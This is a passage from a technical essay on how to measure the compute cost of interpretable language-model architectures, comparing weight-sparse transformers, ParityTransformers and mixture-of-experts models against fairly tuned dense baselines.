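Gao and colleagues usually use a network with eight layers and a vector of 2,048 numbers per token, which has about 400 million weights. If one in a thousand is nonzero, as in their sparsest models, the network has 400,000 nonzero weights. The FLOP rule gives 2.4 billion FLOPs per training token for the whole network, or 2.4 million for the nonzero weights alone.

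Whether sparsity appears to hurt depends on which of these numbers stays fixed. Gao's group found that the loss got worse when they zeroed more weights and kept the total constant, but improved when they enlarged the network and kept the number of nonzero weights constant. A larger network has more places to put each connection, and the choice of place carries information. If one in a thousand weights is nonzero, specifying which ones takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to its value. A dense network with 400,000 weights doesn't have this extra information, so matching nonzero parameters favours the sparse model. Gao's group also add a dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one. With their vocabulary of 2,048, the table has 4.2 million entries, ten times the number of nonzero weights in this example.

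Counting only nonzero weights is even more misleading for training. For each weight matrix, a training step computes three matrix products of about equal size. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the third computes how to change the weights. The first two use the sparse weights, so in principle they could skip the zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and it has to cover weights that are currently zero because the training method updates every weight before deciding which ones to keep. Even if every multiplication by a zero weight were skipped, about a third of the FLOPs would remain.

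The optimizer, AdamW, also keeps two dense running averages for every weight. Training therefore stores four numbers for each position in the matrix (the weight, its gradient and the two averages), so storing only the weights compactly would save at most a quarter of that memory.

The saving also shrinks because the limit on nonzero weights tightens gradually. The network starts dense and reaches its target sparsity halfway through training (80 percent of the way for the largest, sparsest models). With a linear decline over the first half, about 25 percent of the weights are nonzero on average, some 250 times the final fraction. Even if zero weights took no compute, training would then use only half as many FLOPs. Gao's group report that a much faster decline gave similar losses in some experiments, which would bring the saving back towards two thirds.

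Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, offer a more principled parameter count for networks that lose weights during training. They replace N in the Chinchilla formula with the average number of weights remaining over the run. They found that sparse and dense models with the same average and the same number of training tokens ended with similar losses, for final sparsities up to 80 percent, and concluded that sparse training matches dense training at equal compute and yields a smaller model to serve.

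But their "effective compute" is the compute a machine would need if it skipped the removed weights, whereas their software masked those weights and still multiplied them. On the schedule they recommend, a model that ends up 80 percent sparse keeps about 40 percent of its prunable weights on average over training, so the hardware did roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic they counted for those weights. The result is good evidence that moderate sparsity does little harm to learning, but it does not show that anyone can train such a model with the same compute as the dense one.

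### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

In their discussion of limitations, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more training and inference compute than dense models of comparable capability. In Appendix B they explain why sparse training is slow, but give no calculation for those figures. Besides the dense gradients and the gap between the GPU's matrix units and its other units, they list the time spent selecting the largest weights and activations, for which the standard software uses a slow sorting routine. The group tried some faster code early on but decided that rebuilding their software around it would slow the research down, so the estimate describes research code that nobody had tuned for speed.

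The extra inference compute may come from the hardware rather than from the sparsity constraint itself. Suppose the estimate applies to a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand, running on hardware that multiplies all the zeros. (The paper does not tie the estimate to a particular sparsity.) The inference figure then implies that an equally capable dense model has between a thousandth and a hundredth as many weights, or 0.4 to 4 million in the example above. That is one to ten times the number of nonzero weights in the sparse model. On a hypothetical machine where multiplying by zero took no compute, the sparse model would need no more compute than the dense one, and might need less.

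Only part of this saving is available on a real GPU. Gao's group found that the GPU's general-purpose units, which can skip zeros, become faster than its matrix units once fewer than 1 percent of the weights are nonzero. If the two are equally fast at 1 percent and running time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a model with 0.1 percent nonzero weights would run ten times as fast as with dense arithmetic. The inference multiplier would then be 10 to 100. Training would run less than three times as fast as long as the weight gradients stay dense, so its multiplier would still be above 30.

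Recent work on faster software has produced much smaller gains, mostly at lower sparsity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports training speed-ups of up to 21.9 percent for billion-parameter models with unstructured sparsity. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when about half of a network's weights are removed, no earlier code for scattered zeros could beat ordinary dense multiplication on a modern GPU. Their code does, but only for generating text in small batches, where much of the time goes on reading weights from memory. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes weight-sparse training as needing substantially more compute than ordinary training.

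Developers can also arrange the zeros in a pattern that suits the chip, which makes the hardware more efficient but may reduce the model's performance further. The matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs can skip zeros if at least two weights in every group of four are zero, which at most doubles their speed. Lu and colleagues list results for Llama-7B after a standard pruning method removed half its weights. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rose from 5.47 to 6.88 when the zeros could fall anywhere and to 11.3 when they had to follow the pattern. These are increases in loss of 0.23 and 0.73 nats. The models were not retrained after pruning, so these figures probably overstate the damage to a network trained with the pattern from the start.

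*Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tests a layer that combines a small dense component with a sparse matrix in which 5 percent of the weights are nonzero. The layer was prohibitively slow when its nonzero weights were scattered. Grouping them into 16-by-16 blocks gave 1.49 times the dense speed, and 64-by-64 blocks gave 2.33 times. But a 64-by-64 block connects 64 inputs to 64 outputs, so a neuron could no longer have just a handful of connections, which was the point of weight sparsity.

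The capability lost also depends on which parts of the network have to be sparse. In ablations by Gao's group, the dense next-token table improved the loss, and it is simple enough to read directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a design by Drori (2026) that attaches a dense output layer to a sparse core and recovers more of the lost capability than a fully sparse model. A single multiplier for "weight sparsity" doesn't show which parts were left dense.

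### ParityTransformers: tokens multiplied by time

Mack and colleagues made the same loss-matched comparison for the large ParityTransformer and two smaller ones, each time with a tolerance of 1 percent. The ratio of training tokens measures how much less the constrained model learns from each token, and the ratio of time per token measures how much the bottleneck slows the processing of each token. Multiplying the two gives the ratio of machine time. The "levels" in the table are the stages in which the model searches its catalogue of features.

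| ParityTransformer | Tokens, relative to dense | Time per token, relative to dense | Machine time, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8.2 |
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 9.4 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19.4 |

The paper's estimate of 8 to 14 is for the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, but only the 8 follows directly from a model of that size. The paper does not derive the 14, which happens to match the figure for the small two-level model. The small three-level model's figure is well outside the range. Training the larger ParityTransformer took about 160 GPU-hours and cost about $640, so a dense model with the same loss would have cost around $80.

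The split between hardware and constraint here is nearly the reverse of the one for weight-sparse models. Perfect software would remove the slowdown of 1.22 but leave the token ratio of 6.7. Mack's group had already dealt with most of the hardware problem by computing catalogue entries instead of storing them. When they put an ordinary learned catalogue at every layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, training ran 3.15 times slower than the dense baseline, and the total parameter count rose to 4.5 billion. If the token ratio had stayed at 6.7, that slowdown would have raised the machine-time multiplier from 8.2 to 21. A learned version of the three-level catalogue, which would have brought the total to 14.2 billion parameters, ran out of memory.

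### What the dense baseline's training schedule does to the ratio

Mack's group trained the large dense baseline twice. They planned the first run for 26 billion tokens but stopped it at 6.82 billion, when its loss came within 1 percent of the target. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had not yet begun its planned decline. Loss usually falls faster during that decline, so stopping before it wastes tokens. They planned the second run for 3.0 billion tokens and let it finish, and it reached about the same loss with less than half the data.

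Mack's group rightly based their token ratio on the completed run; the interrupted run would have given a multiplier of only 3.6. But the paper is inconsistent about which run produced the benchmark scores. The results table lists the baseline at 3.0 billion tokens, while according to an appendix the scores come from the run that stopped at 6.82 billion. If the appendix is right, the ParityTransformer took 3.6 times the baseline's machine time, not 8.2 times, to match it on HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

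Mack's group stopped the small baseline at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens, again before the learning rate began to fall, so the multipliers of 13.8 and 19.4 are probably too low. If finishing the schedule cut the tokens needed by a factor of 2.3, as it did for the large model, the multipliers would be about 31 and 44. The number of tokens a run needs to reach a given loss depends on the schedule as well as the architecture. Dehghani and colleagues give another example, an image classifier that learned much faster on a short schedule but ended up worse than on a long one.

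### What the baseline's size does to it

Mack's group gave the completed baseline the same 1.3 billion parameters as the ParityTransformer, although a smaller model trained on more tokens would probably have reached the same loss with less compute. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues can estimate how much less. The task is to minimize 6ND while keeping the predicted loss constant:

A/N^α + B/D^β = R

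R is the predicted reducible loss. With the published constants, the actual baseline has a model-size term of 0.32 and a data term of 0.91, so R is 1.24. The predicted full loss is 2.93, close enough to the measured 2.83 for a rough estimate. For a given R, compute is lowest when the model-size term is β/(α+β) of R, or 45 percent. In the actual baseline it is only 26 percent, because the model is too large for its data.

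Setting the terms to 0.56 and 0.68 and solving for N and D gives about 260 million parameters and 8.7 billion tokens. That takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs instead of 2.3 × 10¹⁹, or 0.58 times the compute. Dividing 8.2 by 0.58 raises the multiplier to about 14.

This estimate is less sensitive to the choice of constants than the conversions from loss to compute were, because it only trades parameters against tokens at a fixed loss. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a multiplier of 13, and a newer refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives 14 again. Constants fitted to a different web dataset in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) give 12.

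FLOPs are not exactly proportional to machine time, however, because GPUs process small matrices less efficiently. Mack and colleagues measured that their 205-million-parameter dense model processes tokens only 5.5 times faster than the 1.3-billion-parameter one, although it is 6.4 times smaller. With this adjustment, the smaller baseline would take about 0.67 times as long to train as the actual one, and the multiplier would be 12.

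This calculation resizes only the dense model, but the ParityTransformer might also do better at another size. If the bottleneck makes each training token worth 1/6.7 of a token to a dense model, then a smaller ParityTransformer trained for longer would save the same proportion of FLOPs as the resized dense model. The multiplier would then fall back towards 8, though not all the way, because the bottleneck slows small models more. The small models' higher token ratio is evidence against the 1/6.7 assumption, but weak evidence, because their baseline was interrupted. Testing the assumption would require training ParityTransformers of several sizes on different numbers of tokens. Until then, 8 to 14 is a reasonable range for the 1.3-billion-parameter model's multiplier, with the upper half more likely if ParityTransformers gain little from resizing.

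By the same formula, resizing the small dense model, which had about 10 tokens per parameter, would save only 7 percent. So the multiplier's apparent fall with scale, from 13.8 to 8.2, may be partly because the large baseline was further from its best size.

### What a 1 percent tolerance hides

A tolerance of 1 percent is looser than it sounds. At a loss of 2.808, it allows the dense baseline to end anywhere between 2.780 and 2.836. With the model size fixed, the Chinchilla formula estimates that reaching those losses takes 3.6 and 2.9 billion tokens respectively. The token ratio could therefore be anywhere from 5.5 to 6.9, and the machine-time multiplier from 6.7 to 8.4, without breaking the matching rule.

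The actual baseline was 0.020 nats worse than the ParityTransformer. It would have needed about 3.25 billion tokens to match exactly, which lowers the multiplier from 8.2 to 7.5. For the small two-level model, the dense baseline was better by 0.023 nats, so correcting for the mismatch raises the multiplier from 13.8 to about 15. Both comparisons are within the tolerance, but their errors make the multipliers for the two sizes look closer than they are.

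Mack's group ran most of its interpretability tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model trained with two extra objectives meant to improve its features. This version has a higher loss, 2.842 instead of 2.808, and the same correction gives it a multiplier of about 8.6. The difference is small, but the performance penalty should be measured on the same model as the interpretability.

Because the tolerance is a fixed percentage of loss, it also corresponds to more compute as models improve. For dense models sized optimally for their compute budget, a 1 percent change in loss in either direction corresponds to changing compute by about 15 percent at a loss near 2.8, and by a factor of about 1.5 at a loss of 2.0. Anyone matching strong models should interpolate between runs on either side to get an exact match, or at least set the tolerance in compute instead of loss.

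### Loss-matched or compute-matched

A compute-matched comparison of the same two architectures would be much more favorable to the dense model. In the machine time that the ParityTransformer needed for 20 billion tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter dense model could have processed 24 billion. By the Chinchilla formula, this would have lowered its loss by about 0.4 nats, to roughly 2.4. The ParityTransformer would then give the correct next token about a third less probability than the dense model (by geometric mean), and it would be unlikely to keep up on benchmarks as it did in the published comparison.

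Loss matching is still the right choice for testing whether an architecture is easier to interpret. If the dense model were much more capable, its internals might be harder to follow just because it had learned more. Matching loss removes most of that difference in capability. But it doesn't measure how much capability a developer with a fixed budget would give up by choosing the interpretable architecture.

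Each way of measuring a budget also has weaknesses. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that training time is proportional to the bill for rented hardware, while FLOPs don't depend on hardware but have no universal definition. Parameter counts leave out most of what determines running time. For sparse models, it helps to report both the FLOPs the machine performed and the FLOPs it would need if it could skip every zero. The difference indicates how much the model might gain from better hardware or software.

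| Question | Hold equal | Then compare |
|---|---|---|
| How much more would it cost to train an interpretable model this good? | Loss or benchmark score, with each model at its best size | Machine time and money |
| How much weaker will the model be on a fixed training budget? | Machine time on the same hardware | Loss and benchmark scores |
| How much of the tax could better chips or software remove? | Loss | FLOPs performed, and FLOPs without the zeros |
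| What happens if good training text is scarce? | Tokens, with each model at its best size | Loss |
| What does the constraint do to a network of a given size? | Total parameters and tokens | Loss |
| Which model can run on a given machine? | Peak memory, measured separately for training and inference | Loss and benchmark scores |
| What will users lose at a given price and speed? | Inference cost and response time | Scores on the tasks they bring |
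| Is the constrained model easier to understand than an equally capable dense one? | Loss, matched closely | Measures of interpretability |

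## What mixture-of-experts disputes teach about equal budgets

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether mixture-of-experts models (MoEs) outperform dense ones. Careful experiments have given opposite answers, mostly because the experimenters held different resources equal. The dispute matters for the interpretability tax because the measured gap between MoEs and dense models grew, shrank and changed sign as the controls changed.

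### Routing and the two parameter counts

An MoE layer replaces a transformer's MLP with several MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts to run for each token. The router is usually one small matrix. Multiplying it by a token's vector gives a score for each expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest probabilities, multiplies each one's output by its probability, and adds the results.

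Training can't directly adjust an all-or-nothing choice of experts, so the router learns through the multipliers. If an expert's output helped, training raises its probability, and the layer becomes more likely to choose it for similar tokens. Left alone, routers tend to favour a few experts, which then get most of the training. Designers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss:

balance penalty = E Σ fᵢpᵢ

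E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. The penalty is high when the router gives a few experts high probabilities and sends most tokens to them. Many designs also cap the number of tokens an expert can process at once, and tokens over the cap skip the layer. Dense models have none of these settings, so a poorly tuned router can make the whole mixture-of-experts architecture look bad.

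An MoE's memory use depends mainly on its total parameters, and its compute per token depends mainly on its active parameters, which can be far fewer. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) uses a design in which an ordinary layer has 4d² weights for attention and 8d² for the MLP, where d is the length of the token vector. If 64 experts of the same size replace the MLP, the layer stores 4d² + 64 × 8d² = 516d² weights. It still uses only 12d² of them for each token, so it stores 43 times as many weights as it uses for that token.

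Such a model can be compared with two natural dense counterparts. One has the same active parameters and needs a 43rd of the memory, while the other has the same total parameters and does 43 times the arithmetic per token. If both sides train on the same number of tokens, the first comparison favours the MoE and the second favours the dense model. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeekMoE, which stores 16 billion parameters, uses 2.5 billion per token, and performs about as well as a 7-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same amount of data. DeepSeekMoE is 2.3 times bigger than the dense model in total parameters but 2.8 times smaller in parameters used per token.

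### Fixed tokens, and the forecast that routing would fade

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, covering six base sizes, up to 512 experts, and three methods of routing. Every model saw 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They fitted the losses with a law whose main part is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

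N is the number of active parameters. The full version of the equation also limits the effect of having very few or very many experts. The third term makes the benefit of extra experts depend on model size. For the best routing method, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. With these values, 64 experts lower the loss by about 11 percent for a model with 100 million active parameters, by 6 percent at 10 billion, and by almost nothing at a trillion. Clark's group calculated that routing would stop helping at 937 billion parameters with this method, and at 85 and 83 billion with the other two methods.

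The forecast was a long extrapolation, since the paper's practical advice was to use routing for models up to 1.3 billion parameters. It was also sensitive to small changes in c. The cutoff is 10^(−b/c), so changing c from 0.009 to 0.010 lowers it from a trillion parameters to 63 billion.

The fixed number of tokens is a bigger problem. With 130 billion training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model gets 100 tokens per parameter, but a 937-billion-parameter model gets 0.14, when about 20 would be normal. The predicted crossover is therefore between two models that nobody would train, because both would have far too little data. Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers held only at 130 billion tokens and expected the cutoff to rise with more. One of their checks supported this, since quadrupling the tokens lowered the loss of a 15-million-parameter dense model by 0.05 and that of its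 512-expert version by 0.07. Hoffmann and Borgeaud, who co-wrote the paper, published the Chinchilla result on balancing parameters and tokens later the same year. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists the variables in five earlier MoE scaling laws, and Clark's is the only one that leaves out the number of training tokens.

Krajewski and colleagues put that variable back. They trained over 100 models on between 16 and 130 billion tokens, and also varied the size of the experts. Their measure of this is granularity, G, the width of an ordinary MLP divided by the width of one expert. At G = 8, each of the 64 full-sized experts becomes eight small ones, and each token goes to 8 of the resulting 512. Active parameters stay the same, but the router can choose more precise combinations. The fitted law adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

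L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters. Smaller experts lower the loss until the router takes too much compute.

With each budget divided optimally, the benefit of routing grew with scale instead of fading as forecast. An MoE trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and at 10²⁵ FLOPs the advantage exceeded a factor of 40.

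Krajewski's group explain the earlier forecast by arguing that MoEs need longer training to compete, so a dense model can overtake them when both are trained on too little data. That is plausible, but their own fitted laws don't predict it. The data term is 30.8/D^0.147 for MoEs and 26.7/D^0.127 for dense models, and the dense term is smaller only below about 1,300 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. With D fixed at 130 billion tokens, as in Clark's experiments, the laws predict that the 64-expert model is better at every size. Clark's longer runs and the small-scale reversal described below are better evidence for the explanation.

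The factor of 20 also deserves some caution. The fit has an irreducible loss of 0.47 and exponents of around 0.12, compared with 1.69 and around 0.3 in the fit by Hoffmann's group. With exponents this small, even a modest difference in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. A later paper from an overlapping group gives an example from its savings curves of 40 percent less compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is a factor of only 1.7. The difference is too big to ignore, even though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the later models have at most 32 experts, all full-sized.

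Memory was not equal either. One of the optimal MoEs has a billion active parameters, a training budget of 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and a predicted loss of 2.49. By the same fitted laws, a dense model needs 3.7 billion parameters and 19 times the compute to reach that loss. But the MoE stores 43 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the dense model, so only someone with enough memory to hold them can benefit from the saving in compute.

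### Equal memory

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, asked whether an MoE could outperform a dense model without using more memory. An MoE with the same total parameters uses only some of them on each token. One would expect this to make it weaker, but it also reduces the compute per token, so the MoE can train on more tokens with the same training budget.

They tested this with models of 1.1 billion total parameters. The versions with two and four experts used 36 and 61 percent fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model, so the same compute could train them on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. Both reached a lower loss, even when the dense model had trained past its compute-optimal number of tokens. Both would also take less compute to serve.

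Their scaling law, fitted to over 280 models, also shows when a dense model performs better. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, 16 experts are best for a training budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, 4 for 10²², and a dense model from 10²³ upward. With 80 gigabytes, the dense model becomes best only at 10²⁴. On a server with 640 gigabytes, 16 experts are best even at that budget. This is probably because a small model with a large budget is trained on plenty of data. A dense model with 10 billion parameters and a budget of 10²³ FLOPs is trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, or 170 per parameter. More tokens then add little, but using every parameter on every token still helps.

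Ludziejewski's group also tuned the learning rate separately for each number of experts. Their fitted rule scales the rate by E^(−0.25), where E is the number of experts, so a 32-expert model needs about 42 percent of the dense model's peak rate. When they left E out of the rule, it gave the wrong rate for 32 experts, which could harm the model. Copying the dense baseline's learning rate can therefore put the MoE at a disadvantage, even though both models get the same setting.

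### Equal memory, compute and data

The extra tokens are themselves an advantage, because text is limited and a developer with 2.6 times as much might also have used it to train a better dense model. Li, Xuyang and colleagues therefore matched total parameters, training compute and the amount of distinct text. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. They first searched for a good MoE design, and also tuned the dense baselines' proportions, learning rates and batch sizes.

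To give the MoE its extra training without extra text, they repeated the dense model's dataset. At 7 billion parameters, the best MoE was trained on the same 68 billion tokens 4.65 times, and the dense model once. The table gives their results in bits per character (lower is better), a form of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer.

| Total parameters | Dense, same compute | Best MoE, fresh text | Best MoE, repeated text | Dense, 1.8 to 2 times the compute |
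|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.4921 | 0.4857 | not run | 0.4808 |
| 3 billion | 0.4833 | not tabulated | 0.4757 | 0.4684 |
| 7 billion | 0.4736 | 0.4543 | 0.4590 | 0.4594 |

So an MoE can beat a dense model with all three resources equal, but it has to use a suitable fraction of its parameters on each token. The best fraction was about 20 percent at every size tested, and at 2 billion parameters the MoE won only between roughly 15 and 48 percent. With fresh text, the best 2-billion-parameter MoE also needed 4.6 times as many tokens as its dense counterpart.

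Repeating text also reduced the MoE's advantage by about a quarter at 7 billion parameters, and on downstream tests it lowered knowledge scores more than reasoning scores. Two passes over half as much text did almost as well as one pass over all of it, but further repetition made the 7-billion-parameter models worse. Someone short of text could still do better with an MoE, but by less than the fresh-text result suggests.

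The MoE's advantage also depends on how well the dense model was trained. Fixing both parameters and compute also fixes the dense model's number of training tokens. The dense baselines got 30 tokens per parameter at 2 billion parameters, 19 at 3 billion and only 10.5 at 7 billion, although the paper's stated minimum is 20. The MoE's advantage rose from 0.0064 bits per character at 2 billion parameters to 0.0193 at 7 billion. Some of that increase may come from scale, but some probably comes from training the larger baseline on fewer tokens per parameter.

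Under the Chinchilla formula, a smaller dense model trained on more tokens with the same compute would lower the loss by roughly 0.009 to 0.024 nats per token, depending on whose constants one uses. Assuming about four characters per token, that is 0.003 to 0.009 bits per character, or between a sixth and a half of the gap at 7 billion parameters. The smaller model would also need less memory, which would break the equal-memory rule in the dense model's favour. Matching more resources doesn't always make a comparison fairer, because each added constraint can force one side into a configuration that nobody would choose.

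Equal compute here means equal FLOPs, but MoEs generally get fewer useful FLOPs per second out of the hardware because they move tokens between experts and break large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. Li and Xuyang's group trained the dense models in the last column partly to allow for this. Those models would be the appropriate baselines if MoE training took almost twice as long per FLOP. The MoE would then lose at 2 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion it would win with fresh text but only tie with repeated text, at 0.4590 against 0.4594. So whether the MoE wins under "strictly equal" resources depends on whether the budget is measured in FLOPs or hours.

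### When a small pilot shows the wrong sign

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these studies and the largest by number of runs. It covers over 2,000 trained models, with between 10 and 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. Each MoE had the same number of active parameters and training tokens as its dense baseline, so the two did about the same arithmetic, but memory was not limited. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, following the Chinchilla recommendation.

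From 50 million active parameters upward, even badly configured MoEs often beat the dense baselines. But at 10 and 20 million, every MoE lost, regardless of expert size, number of experts or balancing method. A researcher with a small budget who saw only those results would have had good reason to give up on routing.

Then they trained the small models for longer:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training FLOPs | Lower loss |
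|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | Dense |
| 10 million | 4 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | MoE |
| 20 million | 400 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | Dense |
| 20 million | 2 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | MoE |

Only the amount of training changed. The FLOP figures come from the 6ND rule. The two winning budgets are close to the 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs of a 50-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens, which fits the paper's hypothesis that MoEs need a minimum amount of compute before they become beneficial.

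A more specific reason may be the small number of training updates. With a batch of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, each update uses about a million tokens, so the 10-million-parameter models had only about 190 updates in the short runs and 3,800 in the long ones. The router has to learn where to send tokens while the experts are still learning how to process them. Each expert also trains on only a share of the tokens, whereas a dense MLP trains on all of them. For example, if each token goes to 2 of 64 experts, the average expert trains on a thirty-second of the tokens.

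These models are strange in other ways. The "10-million-parameter" model has three layers and a token vector of 48 numbers, and only about 111,000 of its parameters are outside the embeddings. All sizes used the same learning rate, which was chosen for models with over 100 million active parameters. The exact size at which the sign flips may therefore mean little for other designs. The paper also has an unresolved inconsistency. In the main text, MoEs win at 50 million active parameters, but the test of random seeds at that size lists an average loss of 5.38 for the dense model and 5.70 for an MoE with 64 experts. The standard deviations are 0.02 or less, so chance can't account for the difference. The reversals at 10 and 20 million don't depend on that test, but the claim that MoEs are reliably ahead by the time they reach 50 million looks weaker.

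The result should still worry anyone piloting a modular interpretable architecture, because such a model may also have to learn a division of labour before it can benefit from one. If a researcher stops after a few hundred updates, the measured interpretability tax includes performance lost to an undertrained router, which more training may recover. Training on 20 tokens per parameter does not rule out this error, since the misleading runs used the same ratio.

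A pilot can also mislead in the opposite direction. Clark's smallest models had thousands of tokens per parameter, which gave routing plenty of training time to become useful. A modular model's advantage measured in that setting would overstate what to expect from a large model with far less data per parameter. The sensible precaution is to run both architectures at two or more model sizes, with several token counts at each, and see whether the gap grows or shrinks. This takes little compute for small models. Li and Rothermel's group report roughly 2 GPU-hours for a standard run at 10 million active parameters and 8 at 50 million.

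How the gap changes with more training matters more than its size in any one run. If an interpretable model is 0.1 nats behind after a billion tokens and 0.05 behind after four billion, the first number is a poor estimate of the performance loss at scale. If the gap stays at 0.1, slow routing is unlikely to be the cause.

The controls also determine which design looks best. *Slicing and Dicing* finds that loss keeps improving as a model stores more parameters for each active one, even at a ratio of 128 in the expert layers. Li and Xuyang's group find an optimum at 5 total parameters per active one. These results need not conflict. The first study kept active parameters fixed, so extra experts added memory but almost no compute. The second kept total parameters fixed, so raising the ratio left fewer active parameters to process each token. An interpretability researcher looking for the best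 number of modules would also get an answer that depends on what was held fixed.

### MoEs built for interpretability

Monet and MoE-X are designed to make routing useful for interpretation. Park, Ahn, Kim and Kang built Monet (2025) so that each expert would hold a single kind of knowledge. It has 262,144 experts per layer, too many to store separately, so it forms them by combining smaller shared parts, and its parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts. MoE-X, from *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), treats an MoE layer as one very wide MLP in which few neurons are active. It also encourages sparse activations inside each expert, and its router favours the experts whose activations would be sparsest.

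Monet mainly compares its models with dense models that have the same total parameters, and reports competitive benchmark scores. Ludziejewski's group also matched models on memory, but they searched for the best number of tokens on each side, which Monet doesn't do. A comparison at one token count also can't show whether the gap is closing or widening. Monet's result is good evidence that an MoE with a huge number of tiny experts can work at all, but calculating a compute multiplier would also require dense models trained for the same number of GPU-hours, at several budgets.

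The MoE-X paper reports performance comparable to dense models on chess and language, and better perplexity than GPT-2. Beating GPT-2 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ordinary routing already improves performance a lot. Clark and colleagues estimate from their fits that a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts performs like a dense model with 370 million parameters. An interpretable MoE of that size could therefore lose much of the benefit of routing and still beat a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

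This is the main control that a dense baseline can't supply. An interpretable MoE differs from a dense model in two ways, since it has routing as well as constraints meant to make it readable. Its loss gap is the sum of two effects:

gap to dense model = loss added by the interpretability constraints − loss removed by routing

A gap of zero between an interpretable MoE and a dense model could mean that the constraints do no harm and routing gives no benefit, or that two large effects cancel. In the experiments at 7 billion parameters, the best ordinary MoE beat the dense model by 0.0193 bits per character, and it even beat a dense model with 1.9 times the compute. An interpretable MoE that only tied with the dense model in that setting would have lost that whole advantage, which is equivalent to a dense model losing about half its training compute.

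Separating the two effects requires an ordinary MoE with the same total and active parameters, the same training text, and a learning rate and router tuned for it. The dense baseline still helps a developer decide whether to build an MoE at all, but only comparison with the ordinary MoE measures how much performance the interpretability constraints take away.

An ordinary MoE is also the right baseline for measuring gains in interpretability. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers could detect a concept from a few neurons. With only one neuron, they often did almost perfectly on ordinary MoE experts but struggled on dense models. Some of the interpretability of Monet and MoE-X may therefore come with any MoE, so we should credit their special constraints only with what they add beyond an ordinary MoE.

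## Building a dense baseline that is given a fair chance

Equal budgets don't make a comparison fair if one model uses its budget badly. Training a network means choosing a learning rate, a batch size, a schedule and several other settings, known as hyperparameters, and poor choices waste compute. Let w be the compute a run used, divided by the compute a well-tuned run would have needed to reach the same loss. Then

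measured multiplier = true multiplier × (w of the interpretable model / w of the dense baseline)

Suppose the true compute multiplier is 8. If poor settings waste half the dense baseline's compute, its w is 2 and the experiment gives a multiplier of 4. If the interpretable model wastes half its compute instead, the experiment gives 16. Leaving both models untuned is fair only if both waste the same proportion of their compute, which is unlikely when they respond differently to the same settings.

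Both errors are easy to make. People who propose an architecture spend most of their effort getting it to work, and may take the baseline's settings from an old paper. But an interpretable model is often trained with a recipe that other people spent years refining for dense models.

### Pruning against training from scratch

To prune a network, researchers usually train a large one, remove the parts that seem least important, and retrain what remains (fine-tuning). Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, layers or the filters of an image network, and leaves a smaller dense network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. Many researchers assumed that training the small network from scratch would work less well than pruning.

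Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested that assumption on seven pruning methods for image classifiers. They took the small network that each method produced, gave it new random weights, and trained it from scratch. Because a small network does less arithmetic per image, they tried both the same number of passes through the data (epochs) as the large network and enough extra epochs to bring the compute closer to the large network's. The table gives some of their percentage accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

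| Network and what pruning removed | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch, same epochs | From scratch, extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, some filters | 72.29 | 72.55 | 72.91 |
| VGG-11, half the channels | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| VGG-16, 60% of individual weights | 73.63 | 71.50 | 73.42 |
| ResNet-50, 60% of individual weights | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

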